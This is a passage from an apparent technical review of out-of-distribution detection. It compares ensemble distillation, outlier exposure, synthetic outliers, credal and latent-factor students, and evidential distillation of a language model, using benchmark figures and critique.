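- In gender recognition, the training faces belong to people aged 18 to 59, and the novel faces are younger or older.
- In telling cats from dogs, the novel images show five dog breeds and three cat breeds that the training set lacks.
- In sorting animals into mammals, birds, fishes and a group of reptiles and amphibians, the novel images show other species.
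- In recognising 20 kinds of object, the novel images come from a similar dataset that other people collected at another time.

The teacher was an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks. Plain distillation used the ensemble's predictions on the training images and a loss on the true labels, at half the weight. G-distillation added the ensemble's predictions on related, unlabelled images, about a quarter as many as the training images. For example, the gender task used celebrity faces and the cat-dog task used ImageNet. Li and Hoiem made sure no image appeared in both the auxiliary and test sets.

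They compared both students with temperature scaling, which uses no ensemble or auxiliary images and adds one parameter. The table shows the percentage reduction in negative log-likelihood relative to a single uncalibrated network, first on familiar images and then on novel ones. A minus sign means the method made predictions worse.

| Task | Temperature scaling | Plain distillation | G-distillation | Ensemble |
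|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 12 / 26 | 8 / 33 | 13 / 38 | 24 / 33 |
| Cats and dogs | 23 / 30 | −13 / 22 | −18 / 27 | 40 / 46 |
| Animals | 13 / 23 | 7 / 24 | 14 / 26 | 22 / 32 |
| Objects | 0 / 0 | −1 / 5 | −2 / 5 | 4 / 4 |

Adding auxiliary images to distillation improved results on novel images by two to five points in three tasks and made no difference in the fourth. On familiar images of cats and dogs, the error rate was 1.6% for a single network, and it rose from 1.8% with plain distillation to 2.1% with the auxiliary images (G-distillation).

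Li and Hoiem expected G-distillation to fall between temperature scaling and the ensemble, but concluded that neither form of distillation consistently beat temperature scaling. That conclusion is fair for familiar and novel images taken together. On novel images alone, G-distillation reduced errors more than temperature scaling did in three of the four tasks. It also beat the ensemble on novel faces, although the paper states that the ensemble consistently had the lowest errors.

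The best evidence for G-distillation is its low rate of highly confident mistakes on novel faces. Among novel faces that a classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence, the single network was wrong 6.0% of the time and the temperature-scaled network 2.3%. Plain distillation reduced the error rate to 0.24% and G-distillation to 0.12%. On novel cat and dog breeds, however, G-distillation and temperature scaling both had an error rate of 2.2%.

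Some of the benefit seems to come from lower confidence across all images. G-distillation had a higher calibration error than plain distillation on familiar images in all four tasks, and a lower one on novel images in three. On the gender and cat-dog tasks, the best temperature for the students on familiar validation images was below one, meaning they were underconfident on those images. Li and Hoiem left these students unscaled in their main comparison because sharpening the students' predictions made them overconfident on novel images.

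Their full results include the sharpened versions, which allow a fairer comparison because every network is then calibrated on familiar images. Sharpening raised the G-distilled student's negative log-likelihood on novel faces from 0.337 to 0.369, still better than the temperature-scaled network's 0.400. On novel breeds, it raised the student's score from 0.307 to 0.379, much worse than the temperature-scaled network's 0.295. With a larger network, DenseNet-161, the difference on novel faces nearly disappeared, at 0.348 against 0.355.

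In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, G-distillation did about as well as the ensemble because the unlabelled points covered the whole region of novel inputs. Li and Hoiem suggest that G-distillation did less well on photographs because no one can sample the space of novel images so densely, the same difficulty that limits the spiral result.

These results do not measure OOD detection. A good prediction for an unseen breed of dog is a confident "dog", so a student can improve its negative log-likelihood by recognising more dogs. On a true OOD image, the student should instead be uncertain.

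### Transfer sets unrelated to the task

Some studies test whether a student can learn a task using only images from other datasets, labelled by the teacher. The usual reason is that the teacher's owner may be unable to share the original training data. These studies are relevant to uncertainty because they test how far matching a teacher on one kind of image affects a student's predictions on another.

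*Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images* (2017) distilled a CIFAR teacher on unrelated photographs and identified the complexity of the images as a key factor. Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, also found that a teacher could pass on the relationships between its classes through an OOD dataset. Beyer and colleagues trained a student only on pictures of food, labelled with the teacher's probabilities for 37 pet breeds. The student learned to identify the breeds with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. When the training images were related to the task, such as ImageNet images for the pets, accuracy came close to that of a student trained on the original data, though sometimes only after very long training.

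Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, made the widest comparison. They distilled ResNet-50 teachers into ResNet-18 students on up to 50,000 images from each source. The sources included shader images, which are abstract patterns that short graphics programs draw, and "Leaves", random arrangements of plain coloured shapes. The students' accuracies, in percent, were:

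| Transfer set | CIFAR-10 teacher | CIFAR-100 teacher | Pets teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own training images | 96.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet, other classes only | 94.7 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| Food photographs | 93.2 | 71.5 | 60.9 |
| Shader images | 94.0 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| Leaves | 92.1 | 66.0 | 42.2 |
| Random noise | 69.2 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft photographs | 11.4 | 23.0 | 6.5 |

A student trained without any photographs classified 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a CIFAR-10 student trained on the real photographs in the aircraft set did barely better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 teacher presumably labelled most of those photographs as airplanes, so the student learned little about the other nine classes.

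Frank and Davis conclude that a good transfer set makes the teacher predict every class about equally often, covers each class with varied images, and gives information about the boundaries between classes. With the shader images, reducing variety by removing mixup and all other alterations lowered the student's accuracy from 94.0% to 31.8%. To test the importance of boundaries, they shifted the pixels of the aircraft pictures until the teacher's prediction changed from one class to another. The CIFAR-10 student's accuracy then rose from 11.4% to 88.1%.

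Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, had already stressed class balance. They ran each candidate image through the teacher and stopped accepting images for a class once that class reached its quota. With random noise as the images and a CIFAR-10 teacher, balancing raised the student's accuracy from 14.4% to 31.3%.

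Their larger gains are less convincing as evidence for balance. Accuracy rose from 40.5% with SVHN alone to 64.9% with a balanced mixture of SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. But Tiny ImageNet alone, without balancing, gave 66.9%, so the better images could account for the whole increase. Balancing Tiny ImageNet with SVHN digits raised accuracy to 70.6%, a smaller gain. Nayak and colleagues also found that transfer improves as the images get closer to the original data. *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) takes that idea further by using pieces of OOD images to assemble new ones that resemble the training data, since important patterns may otherwise be missing.

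These studies measured accuracy, not uncertainty, and the transfer sets that work best for accuracy may be the wrong ones for teaching uncertainty. Suppose a ten-class teacher labels two transfer sets, and in each set every class is its top prediction for a tenth of the images. If the teacher is 99% confident about every image in the first set but spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes in the second, both sets are balanced by predicted class, but only the second teaches the student to be unsure. Making auxiliary images more like the training data could likewise remove the inputs on which an ensemble's members disagree.

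The choice of teacher is another obstacle. Frank and Davis, and Nayak and colleagues, distilled single networks, which are often confident on unfamiliar images, and a student that matched them closely would be overconfident too. Their students also trained on images from other datasets instead of the original training set. Someone who wants better uncertainty estimates would normally add these images to the training set, and the student would then have to fit both with the same capacity.

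The one-dimensional example suggested that matching the teacher on added inputs might affect the student only near those inputs. These results count against that worry for images, because students that learned from abstract patterns made good predictions on photographs. But none of the experiments measured whether a student trained on one unfamiliar kind of image, such as shader patterns, matches the ensemble's uncertainty as well as its choice of class on another, such as street-number digits, which is what OOD detection requires.

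## Experiments that train on outliers without a teacher

One can also treat added inputs as outliers and train a classifier to give every class the same probability on them, rather than match a teacher's predictions. This requires no ensemble, only an ordinary classifier and a collection of images that show none of its classes. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced the method in 2018 as outlier exposure.

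### The outlier exposure loss

For a classifier with *K* classes, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\ln p(c\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on labelled training images. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the prediction for an outlier *x′*. It reaches its minimum of ln *K*, or 2.30 nats for ten classes, only when all the predicted probabilities are equal. The weight α sets how much the outliers count, and Li and colleagues used 0.5. On an outlier, the gradient for each logit is proportional to the class's probability minus 1/*K*, so training lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above 1/*K* and raises the logits of those below it.

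The choice of target matters most for borderline images. CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and large trucks, but pickup trucks belong to neither. Suppose an ensemble gives a photograph of a pickup a probability of 0.60 for truck, 0.36 for car and 0.005 for each of the other eight classes. A student that copies this prediction has zero distillation loss. The same prediction is 2.09 nats above the minimum outlier exposure loss, so training with outlier exposure pushes the truck and car probabilities down. A student that gives all ten classes equal probability minimizes the outlier exposure loss but has a distillation loss of 1.42 nats.

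The better target depends on what the system should do with pickups. The uniform target is right if the system should flag them, in which case the ensemble's label is too confident, but it discards useful knowledge if "truck" would be an acceptable answer. A clear advantage of the uniform target is that it does not reproduce the ensemble's mistakes.

The drawback is that someone has to decide beforehand which images are outliers. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving a 597-class pool called TIN-597.

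### Corrupted training images

Synthetic outliers avoid the search for a suitable dataset. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, make them from the training images in two steps. The first takes two images from different classes and pastes a rectangle from one into the other:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B$$

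The mask *M* is zero inside the rectangle and one elsewhere. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, where λ is between 0 and 1, so λ = 0.75 gives a rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image. The second step applies a random corruption, such as noise, fog, blur or heavy JPEG compression, at one of five strengths.

These images get their own class instead of a uniform target. The classifier has *K* + 1 outputs, and the probability of the last one, "reject", serves as the OOD score. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that the patches fill the space between the classes, while the corruptions surround each class with outliers and so tighten its boundary.

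On CIFAR-100, their network averaged an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary network's confidence, and was one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network. With another architecture, it scored 99.5%, compared with 86.0% for outlier exposure, even though outlier exposure trained on a large collection of real photographs. The extra images nearly doubled the training time per epoch on Tiny ImageNet but did not slow prediction.

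These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The test sets include the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues exclude because of their visible artefacts, and a network trained to reject corrupted images may be especially good at spotting artefacts. Most of the method's performance also seems to come from the corruptions. On CIFAR-10, corruption without patches reached 99.4%, and the full method reached 99.5%.

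The labels have a more basic problem. When λ is close to 1, the patch is tiny, and the "outlier" is a corrupted photograph of a known class. In one test on CIFAR-10, the network detected 99.8% of OOD images when λ ranged from 0 to 1, but only 77.8% without the extreme values, when λ ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. The network may therefore be learning to reject familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

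Another of the paper's experiments supports this suspicion. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on pictures of dogs from a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, it rejected 78.5% of the dogs, whereas an ordinary network using its confidence score rejected 37.7%. They count this as successfully detecting a change of style. But "dog" is one of CIFAR-10's classes, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition these pictures are familiar inputs that the network should recognise.

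### Noise and a wide target

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to regression, where the network predicts a number and a spread around it. They add random noise to each training input, $\tilde x=x+\epsilon$, and train the network to give a wide distribution there:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(y,\sigma_y^2)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

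The first term fits the data. The second compares the prediction for the noisy input with a normal distribution centred on the true answer *y* but with a large standard deviation σ<sub>y</sub>. The network learns to keep the same central prediction but with more uncertainty. Outlier exposure changes the prediction more, because its uniform target also removes the preference for any one answer.

Usefully, the penalty is much larger for overconfidence than for excessive caution. If σ<sub>y</sub> is 1 and the network's prediction has the right centre, the penalty is 47.2 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1 but only 1.8 nats for one of 10. In their main version, Hafner and colleagues apply the penalty only to uncertainty about the predicted average, so the network can still learn separately how noisy the data are.

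The method assumes that uncertainty taught near the edge of the training data will extend to all inputs beyond it. Hafner and colleagues' one-dimensional experiments support this assumption, but it does not always hold. The student in the earlier one-dimensional example matched its ensemble at *x* = 3 but was badly overconfident at *x* = 10.

Hafner and colleagues mainly tested active learning, in which a network repeatedly selects the next examples to be labelled. On a dataset of flight delays, the networks started with ten labelled flights and added ten at a time. Those trained with the noise penalty predicted later flights much better, while the others overfitted the few flights they had. The result wasn't sensitive to the exact amount of noise. With all 700,000 training flights, however, the penalty made no difference to the log-likelihood and increased the average error from 24.6 to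 24.7 minutes. They did not test image classifiers, for which they suggest using blended images instead of independent noise.

### Generated images near a class boundary

Diffusion models can produce outliers that look like photographs. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, use one to generate images just beyond the boundaries between classes, on the view that these say most about where the familiar region ends. Their procedure has five steps:

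1. Train an image encoder so that its features for a photograph line up with the text embedding of the class name. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.
2. Move each training image's feature vector *z* in small steps that increase the classification loss, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
3. Keep the 5% of feature vectors that needed the fewest steps.
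4. Push these across the boundary and two steps further.
5. Put each result into the prompt of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in place of the class name, and generate an image.

Each step in the second and fourth stages has the form

$$z\leftarrow z+0.015\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\big)$$

where *f* is the classifier and ℓ its loss. Liao and colleagues generated 100,000 images in this way.

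Training on these images uses a different loss from outlier exposure. The loss uses the energy of each image, $E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$, where the $z_c$ are here the classifier's logits. A small extra network learns to tell real training images from generated ones using the energy alone. Large logits give a low energy, so the classifier can mark an image as an outlier by lowering its logits, without making the class probabilities equal.

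The table gives average AUROCs in percent. DreamOOD, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, also generates images but does not target the class boundaries.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence score | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| DreamOOD | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| BOOD | 97.4 | 92.4 |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 was very large, and accuracy fell by only one point. But on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, BOOD did only slightly better than DreamOOD. The CIFAR-100 tests used digits, scenes and textures, so they provide little evidence about performance on near-OOD images. The whole procedure took about 17 hours, almost half of it spent generating images.

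Liao and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Choosing feature vectors at random and pushing them over the boundary gave 89.8%. Choosing those near the boundary without pushing them gave 7.8%, far worse than guessing. The images generated without the push presumably showed known classes, so the wrong labels taught the network to treat familiar objects as outliers. An ensemble teacher would have been safer, since it could have recognised these objects and labelled them accordingly.

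### What common benchmarks find

Researchers who propose a method usually choose their own test sets, which makes OpenOOD v1.5 a useful check. Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 three times with each method. The outlier methods could use images from TIN-597 for the CIFAR tasks. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they could use images from the other 800 classes. VOS uses no outlier images and instead generates outliers as points among the network's internal features. The table shows AUROC in percent, for near-OOD and then far-OOD images.

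| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence score | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

Outlier exposure raised near-OOD detection by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, but by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200. Far-OOD detection improved less on the CIFAR sets and got slightly worse on ImageNet-200. On all three datasets, at least one method without outlier data detected far-OOD images better. Accuracy on familiar images fell by about half a point.

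Methods rarely help more with near-OOD images than with far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble it, and the outlier images in TIN-597 resemble the Tiny ImageNet images in the near-OOD group. A later section discusses the problem of relying on this resemblance.

For comparison, the ensemble in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 by about three points over a single network. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks used different training runs, but it suggests that well-chosen outliers with uniform labels can raise this score more than a perfect copy of an ensemble would.

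But training on outlier images does not always help. Zhang and colleagues tested three other methods that do this, and on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images the methods scored 77.1%, 78.0% and 81.0%, against 80.3% for the ordinary network. One of them, UDG, also reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Training on altered images with their true labels is a less demanding alternative on larger datasets. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, a form of mixup, reached 84.1% on near-OOD images, less than a point below outlier exposure, and 90.8% on far-OOD images, higher than outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied images of the known classes make a network rely less on incidental features that outliers may share. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues do almost the opposite, labeling altered images as outliers.

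Zhang and colleagues did not test any outlier method on the full ImageNet dataset because they could not easily find outlier images distinct from the test sets. Generating outliers avoids this problem. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a training photograph and uses a multimodal language model to list everything in it except the main object. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo and a railing. A diffusion model then repaints the picture with these things as its subject, and an OOD score guides the repainting until the image is out-of-distribution for a trained classifier.

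Their method, SynOOD, uses these images to adjust a CLIP-based detector, which compares each picture with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 other words. The results on ImageNet were as follows, again as AUROC in percent:

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based detector before adjustment | 75.5 | 94.3 |
| SynOOD | 77.6 | 96.2 |
| AugMix and ASH, no outliers | 82.2 | 96.1 |

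The generated outliers added about two points in each column. The last row combines AugMix, which trains on altered images with their true labels, and ASH, which adjusts the trained network's internal activations. This combination detected near-OOD images better than SynOOD did, but it learned from over 1.2 million ImageNet images, while SynOOD learned from 50,000. The near-OOD figures are also not strictly comparable because the SynOOD tests include an extra dataset.

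### The cost under changed conditions

A deployed classifier will encounter both new objects and familiar objects in new conditions. Li, Lu and colleagues, who criticize OOD detection, measured how outlier exposure affects performance on both. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure on TIN-597, and averaged the results over three runs.

Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures and Places365, but not from MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from natural photographs. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that what separates familiar images from one kind of outlier doesn't separate them from every other kind.

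They then measured accuracy on images of CIFAR-10's classes under changed conditions, using three test sets. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain images of similar objects from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these sets by over 10%. The half-point loss on ordinary test images in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark therefore leaves out most of the lost accuracy.

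The choice of outliers may account for part of this loss. TIN-597 consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and STL-10 and CINIC-10 also draw on ImageNet. A network could learn to treat pictures that look like these as outliers, whatever they show. That wouldn't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so I doubt it is the only cause.

Teacher-labelled images may avoid much of this harm, since an ensemble that still recognises a blurred truck will label it "truck". Li and Hoiem's results on unfamiliar examples of known classes suggest this, but none of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of label on the same images.

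### Whether detection is the right target

Li and colleagues' broader objection is that uncertainty about which known label is correct differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one of their experiments, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. They also found that, across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two-thirds of the OOD images. Uncertainty did not reliably separate OOD images from familiar photographs that contain several ImageNet classes either, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

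In their view, outlier exposure does not solve the problem because the network still has only the known classes to choose from. They consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural remedy, but found it works only for outliers like those in training. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

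The objection is convincing for classifiers trained only on familiar images. It is weaker for outlier exposure, as one can see by working out which prediction minimises the loss. For a given input, the best prediction is the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$p^*(c\mid x)=\big(1-r(x)\big)\,\eta_c(x)+\frac{r(x)}{K},\qquad r(x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

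Here $\eta_c$ is the true probability of class *c* for a familiar input, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar inputs and training outliers. The quantity *r* is the probability that *x* is an outlier, with outliers weighted by α. A network that minimises this loss therefore estimates whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that estimate flattens its prediction.

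The estimate is still mixed up with uncertainty about the label, but the choice of score can reduce this problem. Take a ten-class network and an image with an obvious label but an even chance of being an outlier. The best prediction has a confidence of 0.55 and an entropy of 1.68 nats. A familiar image that could equally well belong to either of two classes has a confidence of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. The familiar image is wrongly ranked as more suspicious by confidence, but not by entropy. With an extra class and the same weighting, the probability of that class is *r*, so uncertainty about the label no longer affects the estimate.

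Part of the objection still stands, because *r* refers only to the outliers used in training. Where both densities are close to zero, the loss barely constrains the prediction, which is consistent with the failures on MNIST and on hamsters. The formula also explains the drop in accuracy. Badly blurred trucks are rare among the training images, and if they are more common among the outliers, the best prediction for them is nearly uniform. Small errors can then determine which class gets the highest probability.

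However, training can sometimes improve both robustness and detection. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their ImageNet benchmark in which corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as familiar. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC because they flagged many of these images as OOD. Training with AugMix raised accuracy in this test from 54.4% to 57.5%, and with one scoring rule it also raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%.

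The objection applies more strongly to distillation than to outlier exposure. An ensemble trained only on familiar images was not trained to estimate *r*, so its labels for added inputs express only uncertainty about the known classes, as do the predictions of any student that copies them. That uncertainty is still useful for deciding when to refer an unfamiliar or ambiguous case to a person.

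## Comparison cases: distillation without added inputs

Added inputs are worth using only if they improve on what a student can do without them. Englesson and Azizpour's ordinary students were overconfident on SVHN even with a temperature of 1 and unsharpened targets, so sharpening can't be the only cause. Later researchers have tried to correct this overconfidence by changing the student's outputs or targets, without adding inputs from outside the training distribution.

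### An interval for each class

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) trains a student to output a range of probabilities for each class. The student's inputs are CIFAR-10 training images with standard augmentation. In the published algorithm, the ensemble and the student process the same input, as in Englesson and Azizpour's procedure.

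The lower limit $l_k$ for class *k* is the lowest probability that any ensemble member gives it, and the upper limit $u_k$ is the highest. All the predictions that stay within these limits form a credal set. To get a single prediction from the set, the method moves the same fraction β up every interval:

$$p^*_k=l_k+\beta\,(u_k-l_k),\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\sum_k l_k}{\sum_k (u_k-l_k)}$$

This choice of β makes the probabilities add up to one. For *K* classes the student has 2*K* + 1 outputs: the probabilities $p^*$, the interval lengths and β. Its loss is the cross-entropy for $p^*$ plus squared errors for the rest. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any prediction in the credal set, data uncertainty is the lowest, and knowledge uncertainty is the difference.

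Suppose four members of an ensemble predict (0.99, 0.01) over two classes and a fifth predicts (0.5, 0.5):

| | Ensemble average | Credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | (0.892, 0.108) | (0.745, 0.255) |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.342 | 0.693 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.183 | 0.056 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0.159 | 0.637 |

The fifth member has only 20% of the weight in the average, but it sets one end of each interval. A credal student therefore learns a more cautious target than an ordinary student does from the same image.

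Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five networks and averaged the results over 15 runs. The AUROCs against SVHN, in percent, were:

| Model and score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, total | 89.4 | 87.6 | 93.6 |
| Ensemble, total | 91.5 | 88.8 | 94.9 |
| Ensemble, knowledge | 90.0 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Ordinary student, total | 91.1 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
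| Dirichlet student, total | 91.0 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Credal student, total | 92.5 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Credal student, knowledge | 93.6 | 88.7 | 96.7 |

With VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the credal student's knowledge uncertainty scored about two points higher than the better of the ensemble's scores. With ResNet-18, it only matched the ensemble, and the ordinary student had the highest score. The credal student's VGG-16 score varied by about two points between runs, so the lead is modest.

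Wang and colleagues' ordinary student beat a single network in all three tests, whereas Malinin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 student did worse than a single network. Labelling may be part of the reason, since the credal algorithm labels each altered image afresh and Malinin and colleagues did not. If Wang and colleagues trained their ordinary student in the same way, its results are the closest available substitute for an AUROC for Englesson and Azizpour's procedure. They are weak evidence for that procedure, because the two studies also differed in ensemble size and OOD images, and neither compared the two labelling methods directly.

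Close copying of the ensemble does not seem to explain the credal student's lead. The algorithm divides the members' logits by a temperature of 2.5 before it finds the lowest and highest probabilities, which usually widens the intervals for confident predictions. For example, if two members give the first of two classes logits of 5 and 3 relative to the second, the interval is 0.04 wide at a temperature of 1 and 0.11 wide at 2.5. Returning the class probabilities to a temperature of 1 after training does not shrink the student's learned intervals. Wang and colleagues found that 2.5 gave better detection than 1, so departing from the ensemble's actual predictions helped.

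Larger ensembles also improved the teacher but did not clearly improve the credal student. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), a credal set taken directly from an ensemble reached an AUROC of 94.3% on SVHN with five members and 95.3% with ten. Wang and colleagues scored their ensembles only by the usual entropies, so some of the student's lead may come from the scoring method rather than from distillation.

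Wang and colleagues also report 96.5% for the VGG-16 credal student on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which they count as OOD, although such images are familiar under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The method may also be hard to extend beyond ten classes. Wang and colleagues warn that with 100 or 1,000 classes, most probabilities are close to zero, which could make training unstable.

### Random draws from one student

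The Gaussian process that Park and colleagues use in place of the Dirichlet can generate whole sets of predictions. For an input *x*, the logits are

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+L\,Z\,\Phi(x)$$

The student network computes the average logits μ(*x*) and a short list of numbers Φ(*x*) (eight for the CIFAR tasks). *L* is a learned matrix shared across all inputs. *Z* is a matrix of standard normal random numbers, and each draw of *Z* represents one imaginary ensemble member. After a single pass through the network, drawing more members takes little extra compute.

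In a simplified version with two classes and one random number *z*, the logit is μ + φ*z*. If μ is 2 and φ is 0.1, draws of 1 and −1 give the first class probabilities of 0.89 and 0.87. If φ is 4, the same draws give 0.998 and 0.12. The student can represent disagreement by making φ large. Training alternates between estimating the *Z* that best describes each real ensemble member and adjusting the network to fit those estimates.

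For the OOD test, Park and colleagues trained all the models on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and describe no images from elsewhere. The teacher was an ensemble of four 28-layer networks, and the students had 16 layers. The AUROCs, using knowledge uncertainty, were:

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Four small students, one per member | 90.9 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
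| Dirichlet student | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Latent factor student | 93.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 |

On SVHN, the latent factor student came within half a point of its ensemble, well within the standard error of about two points. On the two near-OOD sets, it scored slightly below the Dirichlet student, although it classified familiar images more accurately (93.4% against 90.9%). The ensemble's 94.0% on Tiny ImageNet may be a misprint, because it is eight points above the ensemble's CIFAR-100 score, while every student scored about the same on both sets. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary student trained to match only the ensemble's average prediction, so the gain over plain distillation is unknown.

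Park and colleagues tried artificial inputs in one experiment, on predicting house prices. Distilling on blends of training examples increased the typical error from 3.23 to 3.59, while distilling on new, real examples reduced it to 2.88. The blends replaced the real examples rather than being added to them, and the test houses were similar to the training houses, so the experiment doesn't test whether added inputs improve OOD detection. The paper also proves a bound on the student's error. Like the earlier bounds, it loosens with distance, in this case distance from the nearest distillation input. The bound may be very loose when a student distilled only on CIFAR-10 photographs is given a street-number digit.

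### Language models distilled on product reviews

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* applies the Dirichlet student to text. The main teacher is a language model, Mistral 7B, that receives each question in roughly 10 to 20 different wordings, and its prediction is a weighted average of the answers. The student is the same model, fine-tuned to give its prediction from one wording, which made it 17 times faster on Amazon reviews. For the OOD test, the students trained only on Amazon reviews, which are either positive or negative. The AUROCs for total uncertainty, in percent, were:

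| Unfamiliar texts | Teacher | Ordinary student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 40 | 45 | 82 |
| YouTube comments | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Yahoo questions | 90 | 83 | 100 |

The teacher did worse than guessing on SST2 because it tended to be more confident about film reviews than about Amazon reviews. The ordinary student had the same fault, but the Dirichlet student did not. A faithful copy can't score higher than its teacher on the same measure, so the Dirichlet student must have learned something other than the teacher's uncertainty.

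*Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) argues that distilling the spread of an ensemble's predictions is useful only when its members disagree. Here the disagreement held almost no useful signal, since the teacher's knowledge uncertainty reached only 47% on SST2. On YouTube comments, the teacher averaged 0.08 nats of knowledge uncertainty and 0.17 of data uncertainty, while the Dirichlet student averaged 0.03 and 0.57. The paper states that the student increases both kinds, but on YouTube and Yahoo the student's knowledge uncertainty was lower than the teacher's.

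The researchers aimed only to match the teacher. They suggest two side effects as causes: the Dirichlet's regularising effect and early stopping, which ends training when the student's predictions of the true labels stop improving. The regularising effect seems more likely, because the ordinary student stopped even sooner, after one epoch on average compared with nearly four, and still failed on SST2.

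The student computes each Dirichlet parameter as one plus a positive number, so with two classes its confidence cannot exceed $(\alpha_0-1)/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. It needs an $\alpha_0$ of at least 100 to be 99% confident. In a separate experiment on YouTube comments, the learned values of $\alpha_0$ were between 2 and 12, which limits confidence to 92%.

The test sets make the gains look better than they are. SST2's film reviews have the same two labels as Amazon reviews, so a model should classify clear ones confidently. Yahoo questions have ten classes, so entropy can reach 2.30 nats, compared with 0.69 for Amazon reviews. The Dirichlet student averaged 2.16 nats on Yahoo, more than is possible for any Amazon review, so its perfect score there is weak evidence. YouTube comments are the fairest test, and the Dirichlet student scored four points higher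 on them than the ordinary student. A different teacher, which sampled the model's weights, detected SST2 better, so the score of 40% reflects one weak teacher rather than a general limit of ensembles.

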